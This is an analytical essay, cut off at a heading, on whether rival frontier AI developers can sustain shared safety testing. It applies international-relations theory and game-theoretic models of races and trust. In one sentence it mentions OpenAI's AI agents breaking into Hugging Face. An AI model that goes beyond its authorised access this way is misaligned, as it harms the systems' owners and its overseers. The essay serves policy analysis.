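# Can frontier AI developers sustain safety cooperation without changing their interests?

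## Beliefs, interests and identities: what the question asks

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers and for the technical lead, and each tests its own models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Some have also begun shared safety testing, in which developers test each other's models, exchange test methods and results, or submit their models to a common tester. If a company lets a rival test its model and publish the findings, it may learn of a flaw that its own staff missed, and customers and officials may trust it more. But the rival also gets a close look at the company's product and can make its flaws public, with no guarantee that the rival will be as open in return.

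OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal of roughly this sort in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Under the terms reported by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, a legally binding contract would let each company test the other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour through an API (the interface that paying customers' software uses), but keep none of the data. Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai described the talks as still going on, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote two days later that the companies had dropped the deal at the contracts stage. The past tense in The Information's headline fits Ehsan's version better. Ehsan also concluded that no voluntary safety agreement can escape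 the trap that ended this one. One failed negotiation can't support such a general conclusion, since the same two companies had completed a cross-test in 2025.

### Forms of shared safety testing

The forms of cooperation differ mainly in how much a company exposes. In the mildest, companies exchange test methods and incident reports without giving outsiders access to their models. Common standards require somewhat more exposure. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies modelled the planned body on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists its planned tasks: supporting outside tests before a model's release, setting rules for reporting accidents, specifying how companies must fulfil their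 earlier voluntary promises, and accrediting auditors. The planners had not decided whether the body would test models itself.

Cross-testing, in which one developer runs its tests on a rival's model, exposes more, though API access to a released model reveals little that a determined customer couldn't find. Access before release exposes the most, and OpenAI has granted it to independent evaluators that do not compete with it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company signed agreements in late 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, their staff may see checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data and some unreleased models. Once several rivals give the same evaluator access, it becomes their common tester.

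### What a company believes, wants and takes itself to be

A *belief* is what an actor takes to be true, including how likely others are to cooperate and what the consequences of each outcome will be. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* recounts an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that rivals who coordinate on the pace of development could break antitrust law, and that the US government would have to issue a narrow waiver. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied that the companies need no waiver to work together on safety. Both men may want the companies to hold the same meetings but disagree about the legal risk.

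An actor's *interests*, or preferences over outcomes, are how it ranks outcomes for their own sake. California's attorney general made an allegation about interests when the state sued OpenAI in 2026, claiming that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. A company with that ranking could fully understand the dangers of its models and still release them early.

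A *preference over strategies* ranks courses of action, and it depends on both interests and beliefs. OpenAI provided a clear example outside safety testing. In August 2026 it gave notice that it would stop providing models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX owns and has since renamed Grok Build, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It reversed that decision in December, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the new contract contains stronger protections on how the models and their outputs may be used. OpenAI's preferred action changed, but both decisions fit the same ranking of outcomes: selling to a customer who keeps the terms is best, not selling is second, and selling to a customer who breaks them is worst.

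Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, qualifies this distinction in two ways. First, it matters only where an actor's best move depends on what it expects others to do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so its ranking of outcomes settles its ranking of actions, and its beliefs about the other side don't affect its choice. Second, an outcome in one game may be only a policy choice in a larger one. Releasing a model first may be the outcome that a product team wants, a means to revenue for the company, and a means for its founders to influence how the technology develops. Anyone who claims that a company's interests have changed therefore has to specify at which level.

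An *identity* is an actor's understanding of what it is and how it relates to others, for example as a rival, enemy or partner. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was partly a dispute about identity, since he accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle what kind of organisation OpenAI ought to be. Identity affects testing because whether a request for access looks like help or snooping depends on whether it comes from a partner or an enemy. Identity can also change interests. A company that sees itself as one of several guardians of a dangerous technology may count a rival's accident as its own loss, even if it gains customers as a result.

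### Simple and complex learning

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) distinguished simple from complex learning. In simple learning, an actor uses new information to choose better means to the same goals. In complex learning, it revises the goals themselves or their order of priority. Nye was writing about the nuclear superpowers, but the distinction also applies to companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. If a developer responds to such an incident by inviting outside testers because break-ins bring lawsuits and frighten customers, the learning is simple. It is complex if the developer's leaders conclude that they had valued speed too highly, and from then on accept later releases even when nobody outside would notice the difference.

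Neither simple nor complex learning leads automatically to cooperation. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, likens Nye's two kinds to what organisation theorists call single-loop and double-loop learning. He declines to equate learning with improvement and points out that wrong lessons also change policy. A developer could learn, in the complex sense, that winning matters more than it had thought. Simple learning can also intensify a rivalry. Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, classify India's missile defences and Pakistan's countermeasures as simple learning. Each side found better means to an unchanged end, and the competition grew.

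It also matters who learns. Khan and Jacobs cite two conditions that the nuclear scholar Peter Lavoy sets for complex learning by governments. Leaders must challenge basic assumptions, and they must work in an organisation that retains what it has learned and rewards people for re-examining its goals. For a company, this means that a chief executive's change of mind has little effect until the company changes its release rules, budgets and grounds for promotion to match. Otherwise, the new thinking may be lost when the chief executive leaves.

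### Three routes to cooperation

Developers can come to cooperate because they correct their beliefs. They may have overestimated how much they would lose by letting a rival test their models, or underestimated the chance that the rival would reciprocate. They can also come to cooperate because their interests or identities change. It seems that these are the only two possibilities, and that developers who don't cooperate must either misjudge their situation or want the wrong things.

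Besides correcting a developer's beliefs or changing its interests, a common third route to cooperation is an *outside incentive*, a reward or penalty that comes from law, liability, customers or regulators. For example, a developer might rank sales above everything else and believe, correctly, that a rival's published tests of its model would reduce its sales. It has no error to correct and no wish to change. Then a legislature fines companies that refuse testing, or large customers stop buying untested models, and the developer opens its model to testing. Its beliefs were accurate throughout and its interests stayed the same, but the payoff changed.

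OpenAI's agreements with the four evaluators may be an instance. They followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI announced them after California had sued. OpenAI said the assessments "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord, a one-page document that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and that provides for independent assessment of safety controls. ITPro goes further, concluding that political pressure forced OpenAI into the agreements. The Accord on its own is a weak incentive because, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, it carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. If pressure did lead to the agreements, more of it probably came from the lawsuit and the prospect of legislation.

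Outside incentives can also discourage cooperation. The Center for AI Safety reports that plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google under antitrust law, accusing them of agreeing to lower the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. A developer that wants to cooperate and trusts its rivals to do the same may still hold back if it expects to lose in court.

In practice the routes mix. A standards body that circulates accident reports would correct beliefs. It would also change payoffs if insurers or customers began to require its certificates. Years of joint work in its committees might change how the companies' staff regard one another.

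### Starting cooperation and sustaining it

To start cooperating, a company needs only to find the arrangement worthwhile when it signs. Continuing is harder when payoffs worsen, such as when a rival's testers find a serious flaw a week before a launch, a competitor outside the arrangement takes the lead, or a judge treats safety meetings as collusion. A company that joined because it learned that testing was inexpensive has no reason to stay once testing becomes expensive, unless the benefits still exceed the cost. A company that joined under threat of a fine stays as long as the fine exceeds the new cost and officials still collect it. A company whose interests have changed will accept larger losses before leaving, but it will still leave if the losses are large enough.

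Arms control scholars have faced the same problem. In *Explaining the Long Peace*, Doğan lists four conditions that the political scientist Robert Jervis gave for forming and keeping a security regime, a set of shared rules by which rival powers restrain themselves. The great powers must want the regime; each must believe that the others value mutual security as it does; none can believe that expansion is the safest course; and war and pursuing security alone must look costly. These conditions involve interests, beliefs and costs, and any of them can stop holding after an agreement is signed. For example, the third condition fails if a developer comes to believe that a commanding lead is its best protection, even if it fears accidents as much as before.

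### Telling the routes apart

Outsiders can see what companies do, but the same conduct fits several motives. In September 2026 the leading developers called for federal oversight and embedded outside evaluators. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* interprets the campaign as a way to impose compliance costs on smaller competitors, and notes that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has described it similarly. Companies that sincerely feared accidents would have made the same demands. AI Central's better evidence is that the Accord was weaker than anything the signatories had requested in public, but a company that wanted stronger terms could also have signed it because it was the only text on offer.

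Historians of the Cold War have the same difficulty. Doğan adopts the reading that the Cuban missile crisis led Washington to rethink its approach to security, while Moscow adapted its policy but kept its strategic outlook. Both then signed the same treaties. In *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis on the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, Weil (2011) assumes that beliefs can't be observed directly and looks for traces of them in memoirs and official records. Few such records from AI companies are public, though litigation and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiries may produce some.

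Four signs would help, because the routes lead one to expect different things of each.

| Sign | If beliefs changed | If interests or identities changed | If outside incentives did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation survives a rise in its cost | Only while expected benefits still exceed the cost | Yes, up to a higher limit | While penalties exceed the cost |
| The company bears costs without reciprocity | Not if it was counting on reciprocity | Yes | Yes, if the law binds it whatever rivals do |
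| Its private reasons match its public talk of safety | Partly; private talk turns on expected gains | Yes | Often not; private talk turns on courts, regulators and customers |
| It reverses course once the information changes | Yes | Slowly or not at all | Mainly when the news concerns enforcement |

Each sign can mislead. Cooperation may survive becoming more burdensome because its benefits were very large to begin with, so an observer needs to estimate how far they originally exceeded the burdens. A developer that accepts burdens its rivals don't share may be trying to get them to follow. Anthropic moved first in offering independent evaluators the access that employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon pledged to match it, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. If OpenAI had refused and Anthropic had gone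 ahead anyway, the offer would have been better evidence of what Anthropic wants.

Private statements can also be tailored to their audience. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's employees that the companies would have to create a standards body without waiting for the US government to lead. Staff meetings are more private than press interviews, but The Information reports that OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies partly in response to employees' fears, so Altman had reason to win them over. Board minutes and internal email would be better evidence.

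OpenAI's reversal over Grok Build is what one would expect of a company that had changed its estimate of a customer's conduct. But complex learning also begins with new information, so a single reversal is weak evidence about whether the company's interests changed. Its response if the information later proved false would be better evidence. A company that had only revised its estimate should then return to its old policy, while one that had come to value safety differently might not.

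### Two bodies of theory

Scholars of international relations have debated these routes for decades, but for states rather than companies. Constructivist theory holds that social interaction forms and changes interests and identities. Weil traces its spread to the years after the Cold War and says its core insight is that ideas matter, because the same balance of forces can lead to different policies depending on how leaders understand it. Constructivists study persuasion, shared norms and socialisation (the process by which members of a group adopt its norms). Jeffrey Checkel treats learning as deliberation that changes people's preferences, and Alexander Wendt has extended the argument to how whole states view one another, as enemies or friends.

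Rationalist theory explains cooperation among actors that pursue given interests under constraints and with limited information. It allows interests to change, and requires only that one can often explain cooperation without assuming they have. Its explanations include corrected beliefs and outside incentives. Rationalists disagree about how far cooperation can go. In Doğan's account, realists stress each state's fear that others will cheat or that a rival will gain more, while institutionalists reply that shared institutions can expose cheating and help states punish it. Both camps assume that no government has authority over states, but AI companies are subject to governments, so outside incentives matter more for them than in most of the literature on states.

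## When better information is enough: the game theory

A company that has refused to cooperate can start cooperating without outside pressure or a change in its interests, provided that it had misjudged its situation. The fullest early statement of this idea for AI is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers at OpenAI. They argued that competition can lead companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would prefer. Their first remedy was to correct mistaken beliefs. They also proposed joint research, more openness to oversight, and rewards or penalties tied to safety standards, so they never claimed that better information is always enough, but their framework makes it possible to work out when it is.

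Askell and colleagues describe underspending on safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each believes it does better by defecting. Under the stricter definition they adapt from the philosopher Jon Elster, each company must do better by defecting whatever the others do. Their looser definition requires only that defecting looks better given what a company expects of the others, so it covers both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, better information about a rival can produce cooperation in the stag hunt but never in the prisoner's dilemma.

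### Four payoffs and five factors

Suppose two companies each have a model ready and must decide whether to put it through shared tests before release. Doing so counts as cooperating, and skipping the tests counts as defecting. Each of the four possible outcomes has a value to each company.

| | The rival tests | The rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **The company tests** | *a*: mutual cooperation | *b*: unreciprocated cooperation |
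| **The company skips** | *c*: exploiting the rival | *d*: mutual defection |

Let *p* be the probability that the company assigns to its rival's testing. The company should test if the expected value of testing is higher than that of skipping:

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Askell and colleagues put this inequality in a footnote and draw from it five factors that favour cooperation. The list closely matches one in Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) for states that arm because they fear one another.

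| Factor in Askell and colleagues | Change in the inequality | Jervis's condition |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Each side expects the other to cooperate |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Mutual cooperation brings larger gains |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Being exploited costs less |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | Exploiting the other brings smaller gains |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Mutual defection costs more |

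Footnote 43 of the paper swaps *b* and *c*, which wrongly implies that cooperation becomes more attractive as the gain from exploiting a rival grows. The main text uses them correctly.

Both lists cover more than beliefs. A payoff in the inequality combines how much a company cares about an outcome with what it thinks the outcome would bring, so it can change for any of the three reasons distinguished in the previous section. Jervis notes, for example, that the gains from cooperation grow if each side comes to value the other's well-being, which raises *a* by changing an interest. The examples in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short summary of the paper, mostly involve changes in the world. Its example of low exposure is the European Union's rule against lead solder. A manufacturer that switched had little to fear from one that didn't, because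 products with lead solder could not enter the EU market. Its example of low advantage is an unusual USB connector, which gains a company nothing because it fits hardly any devices. In both examples, companies have good reason to comply without having corrected a false belief.

### The trust threshold

To isolate the part that beliefs about a rival can play, rearrange the inequality. The difference *a* − *c* is what a company gains by testing instead of skipping when its rival tests. The difference *d* − *b* is what it loses by testing when its rival skips. If both are positive, the company should test whenever *p* is greater than

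*p*\* = (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

This is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's cooperation at which cooperating is the better choice.

Both differences are positive in the stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, as Jervis tells it, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. For the two companies, let *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2. Each likes mutual testing best, but the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two-thirds. A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to test or skip will skip, because testing has an expected value of 2 and skipping 2.5. If both companies reason this way, each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4. If they learn enough about each other to raise their estimates to 0.8, testing is worth 3.2 and skipping 2.8, so both test, though neither has changed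 its ranking of the outcomes.

Beliefs about the payoffs also matter. In this example, raising *a* or *b* by 1, or lowering *c* or *d* by 1, lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-half. If a company had merely misjudged one of these values, correcting the error in this way would reduce the trust it needs to cooperate.

Askell and colleagues name three misconceptions worth correcting. Some people wrongly think they can ignore safety and security risks. Some think the companies' interests conflict more than they do. Others pay unwarranted attention to relative gains, though a company that simply cares about its rank holds no false belief. Their survey of business research suggests a possible fourth misconception, which is overrating the value of being first. Companies that enter a market late can benefit from the leader's research and know more about what customers want, and some scholars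 find that these advantages often outweigh a head start. A developer that makes this mistake sets *c* too high.

Developers may also underestimate the damage from mutual defection. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a race gives safety researchers less time to work with each generation of systems and shifts human and AI labour from safety to capabilities work. If so, developers who count on safety research to make a race safe have set *d* too high, because the race reduces that research.

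A decision-maker can even overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, but not if neither did. He concluded that, on balance, Britain would be better off building.

Better information can also reduce cooperation. British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War that frightened states can look aggressive, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis observes that a policy well designed for a Germany content with the status quo helped destroy Europe. Accurate information about Hitler would have lowered the British leaders' *p*. Similarly, a developer that discovers its rival broke earlier safety promises may rightly lower its *p* below its threshold and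 stop cooperating.

Cooperation lasts only if both companies are above their thresholds and each expects the other to be. A company may trust its rival's intentions and still skip the tests because it suspects the rival doesn't trust it. For this reason, Askell and colleagues want developers to make their shared concerns common knowledge, so that each knows the others know of them. Trust can then grow, because one company's visible confidence gives the other more reason to be confident, but a loss of trust can spread in the same way.

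### When the rival's choice doesn't matter

Now let *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1. If the rival tests, the company gets 5 by skipping and 3 by testing. If the rival skips, the company gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Skipping is better either way, so both companies skip and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round no estimate of the rival's behaviour makes testing the better choice.

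This is the exception Powell described, in which a player's ranking of outcomes is enough to determine what it will do. He suggests that international-relations scholars confused preferences over outcomes with preferences over actions partly because they focused on this one game.

With these payoffs, greater trust even makes defection more tempting. Skipping yields 1 more than testing if the rival is certain to skip, and 2 more if the rival is certain to test. Askell and colleagues say that trust favours cooperation except in anti-coordination games, where each side wants to do the opposite of the other, but this prisoner's dilemma is also an exception.

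### Learning about accidents

A company in a prisoner's dilemma can still change course, without new values or trust in its rival, if it learns how dangerous skipping safety tests is. Suppose it discovers that releasing an untested model carries an expected accident loss of 3 (for example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 30), and that the loss falls on whoever skipped the tests. Subtracting 3 from both payoffs for skipping gives *c* = 2 and *d* = −2, so testing is now better whatever the rival does.

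This result depends on how much of the loss the company bears itself.

| Expected loss borne by a company that skips | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Skip |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Skip |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Depends on the rival |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | Test |

If the company bears only 0.5 and outsiders bear the other 2.5, skipping remains better whatever the rival does, even when the company knows all the facts. Askell and colleagues give several reasons to expect such a split. AI can harm people who never bought it, customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and a company can't pay for catastrophic damage that exceeds its assets. They note that drug companies also profit from reaching the market early but don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the likeliest explanation is that regulation, liability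 and customers make those companies bear more of the losses from failure.

Testing is best in every case only if the company counts more than 2 of the total loss of 3 as its own. Since it already bears 0.5, it would have to take on more than 60 per cent of the 2.5 that outsiders lose, either because it cares about them or because someone makes it pay. Information alone could still be enough for a company that always gave outsiders that much weight but underestimated the harm to them. Askell and colleagues think companies have motives besides profit. They assume otherwise in most of their analysis to examine a worst case, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so.

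A loss between 1 and 2 turns the game into Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both companies. At 1.5, for example, the company prefers to skip testing if its rival tests and to test if its rival skips. It tests only if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to test, so trust again makes cooperation less likely. Jervis warned that states can end up in this game when conflict would be very damaging, with each trying to convince the other that it will stand firm. A moderate safety scare could lead developers to wait for one another to act.

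It also matters whether an accident harms the company that was careful. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model of an AI race, the setback falls only on the developer that ignored precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, both companies lose 3 if one or both skip the tests. Then *a* = 3, *b* = −3, *c* = 2 and *d* = −2, which is a stag hunt with a threshold of one-half. News of the danger isn't enough then, because a company that tests alone pays for the tests and still suffers the accident. Each company also needs to believe that its rival has understood the danger.

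All these calculations assume that people respond to the size of a risk once they know it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found no sign of this. Paired participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. An Unsafe choice brought a larger immediate reward and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it increased that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference to how often people chose Unsafe. In regressions covering 338 participants, people were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and players who had fallen behind tended to choose it more often than those ahead. The researchers had not planned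 these further analyses, so they are weaker evidence than the null result. Company boards also have longer to think than participants in an experiment. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that publicising a danger will be enough when developers are watching each other's progress.

### Repeated play

Developers release models again and again, and a single round makes cooperation look harder than it is. Suppose that the two companies play the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and that each plans to test until the other skips and never to test again after that. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that a company gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. It reflects both the company's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Testing throughout is worth *a*/(1 − δ). Skipping brings *c* once and *d* from then on, which is worth *c* + δ*d*/(1 − δ). Testing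 is at least as good if

δ ≥ (*c* − *a*) / (*c* − *d*)

With *a* = 3, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1, the minimum is 2/4, or 0.5.

Repetition also makes beliefs about the rival matter again. Suppose that δ is 0.6 and that each company chooses between the conditional plan and always skipping. If both follow the conditional plan, each gets 7.5 over the whole game. If both always skip, each gets 2.5. If they choose differently, the one that always skips gets 6.5 and the other gets 1.5. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt with a trust threshold of one-half. If δ rises to 0.8, the threshold falls to one-seventh. Askell and colleagues also note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can resemble a stag hunt. But cooperation is never guaranteed, because two companies that each expect the other always to skip have no reason to start testing, however patient they are.

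A foreseeable end to the race weakens this mechanism. If both companies know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by skipping tests in that round. Testing in the second-to-last round then earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Uncertainty about when the race will end helps, but only if it is unlikely to end soon. A company that values next year's profits at 90 per cent of this year's, and sees an even chance that one developer will have won for good by then, has a δ of 0.45, which is below the minimum. Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round. They also describe an alternative, a perpetual race in which companies keep competing to stay ahead and no release decides the winner for good.

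Cooperation also depends on noticing when a rival defects. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) discusses both reciprocity between states and their ability to recognise whether others are cooperating. If a company can skip the tests for two rounds before its rival finds out, the minimum δ for cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. With four rounds, it rises to about 0.84. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may also neglect safety without intending to, and that agreements often leave unclear what counts as a breach. A rival that retaliates at the first suspicious sign can end an arrangement that both sides were trying to keep, so some forgiveness is useful.

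Finally, cooperation is harder among many companies. Suppose a company in the stag hunt benefits from testing only if all five rivals test, and the rivals decide independently. To reach the two-thirds threshold, the company must believe that each rival is 92 per cent likely to test. Punishment also becomes less precise, because a company that stops testing to punish one defector also hurts the companies that are still testing.

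### When more information raises the risk

The information discussed so far concerns accidents or a rival's intentions. Shared tests also show each developer how capable its rivals' models are, and knowing this can make a race more dangerous.

In the model that Armstrong and colleagues built, several teams race to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works without disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more skill counts compared with cutting corners. With μ set at 2, the model's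 formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A team that knows nobody's capability hesitates to cut corners because it can't tell whether doing so would win it the race. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. Disaster is usually more likely when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, but this can reverse when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 0.78 if teams know only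 their own capability and 0.67 if they know everyone's.

This result doesn't undermine the case for telling developers about accidents, because the model assumes every team already knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. It does point to a drawback of testing for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, because these tests measure a competitor's progress as well as a hazard. The drawback should be greatest for unreleased AI models, since rivals can already examine released ones as customers.

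In later work, this conclusion depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, whereas *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, public knowledge of capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they are far apart, but to sacrifice safety to get ahead if they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, the calming effect is stronger because sacrificing safety does little to improve a competitor's chances.

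Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States realised how close its rival was, gave new priority to a delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. In the case of missiles, by contrast, the US Air Force had no reliable information about the Soviet arsenal and believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it independently. The missile case also fits the model imperfectly, because building too many missiles is different from neglecting safety while developing a new technology.

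Hostility between competitors also matters. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, provided that the rivals are only moderately adversarial or that the state is not very capable. Applied to companies, these models imply that developers can share information about capabilities more safely when a small lead is worth little and losing to a rival would be tolerable. Sharing is most dangerous when a developer learns that it is almost level with a competitor and is convinced that the first company to build a certain system will dominate all the others.

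### What sharing a test costs

The letters in the inequality correspond to costs that companies can estimate, and misjudge.

| Cost of shared testing | Payoffs it changes | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival learns about capabilities or methods | Lowers *b*, and raises *c* for a company that learns without revealing anything | Limited access and a ban on keeping data |
| Testing delays a release | Lowers *a* and *b*; the harm is greatest in *b*, because the rival isn't delayed | Fixed time limits and tests prepared in advance |
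| Published flaws embarrass the company | Lowers *b* most, since under mutual testing the rival's flaws come out too | Private notice and time for repairs before publication |

The legal risk under antitrust law is a further cost of testing together, and it lowers *a*.

The risk a company takes by cooperating on safety depends on what it shares. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four dangers in joint safety work: it may advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival in particular, reveal other sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm. The paper is about states such as the US and China, but companies competing for the technical lead have similar worries about leaks and sabotage.

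They consider common protocols and verification among the less risky areas. A protocol mostly records what all parties already know. Verification methods confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, often without revealing anything else. However, inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security, and a partner could build a hidden flaw into a jointly designed method to cheat later.

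Bucknall and colleagues judge shared infrastructure and evaluations to be riskier. Evaluators often use elicitation techniques to get the best possible performance from a model, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own product. For example, "think step by step" began as a prompt that improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their systems. Joint testing may also require privileged access to the models and to the systems that run the tests. Bucknall and colleagues add that the risks vary within each area. Tests for biased or false answers, for instance, reveal much less of military value than tests of hacking ability.

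Recognizing these differences can help companies correct their beliefs. A developer that refuses all safety cooperation because joint tests might leak its methods is treating every kind of cooperation as if it were as risky as the riskiest kind. It could agree on protocols while revealing little. But protocols alone don't show whether a rival follows them, so they do little to help companies detect violations sooner, which repeated cooperation depends on. Verification and testing help more, but companies have to weigh this benefit against what they expose.

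Companies can also limit the loss from a mistake by starting small. Jervis recommends dividing a large transaction into a series of smaller ones, so that each side sees whether the other has cooperated before it risks more. In the stag hunt above, a company that tests while its rival skips gets a payoff 2 lower than if it had also skipped. If the companies divide the same exchange into ten equal stages, and each stops as soon as the other fails to reciprocate, that loss falls to 0.2. They could begin with a released model and a few agreed tests, and open unreleased models to each other only after both had kept their word for several rounds.

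## Cooperation between unchanged rivals: institutions, relative gains and shallow agreements

Dividing an exchange into small steps helps only if each company can see whether the other has kept its word. States face the same problem, with no government above them. The best-known account of how they cooperate anyway is *After Hegemony* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Keohane. He accepted the realists' premise that states pursue their own interests without a central authority, but argued that realist pessimism about cooperation doesn't follow from it.

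Keohane (1988), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each actor's policies already help the others. In his sense, actors cooperate when each changes its conduct on condition that the others change theirs. They can do this without altruism, shared values or a common purpose.

### What an institution adds

Keohane defines institutions as persistent, connected sets of rules that prescribe roles, constrain activity and shape expectations. In his theory, they help members make and keep agreements they already want. Monitoring shows who has complied, and explicit rules define in advance what counts as a breach. If the standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic required members to report serious accidents within ten days, a late report would be a breach whatever the excuse. Rivals would then be less likely to retaliate over a misunderstanding.

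Institutions also reduce transaction costs, the costs of negotiating, specifying and enforcing agreements. Six developers that wanted to test one another's models would need fifteen bilateral contracts, which one set of common rules could replace. Keohane expects institutions to appear where transaction costs are low enough, compared with the gains from agreement, for an institution to be built. If there were no such costs, nobody would need one.

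Keohane and Robert Axelrod argued in a 1985 article that institutions also make future dealings depend on present conduct. When the same parties meet regularly over several issues, one that cheats risks its reputation and later dealings as well as the current exchange. By 1988 Keohane was less sure how much reputation matters. Governments that had defaulted on their debts did not seem to pay higher interest afterwards, and a party that cheats can hide the breach or treat some partners better than others. A developer that breaks a safety promise may likewise keep its customers if they care mostly about price and performance.

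An institution can outlast the conditions that produced it. Keohane doubts that anyone would now invent the International Monetary Fund in its existing form, but members may stay because the work of building it is already done. Developers might stay in a testing scheme for the same reason after its benefits have shrunk. Long membership is therefore weak evidence that a company's interests have changed.

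### The realist objection

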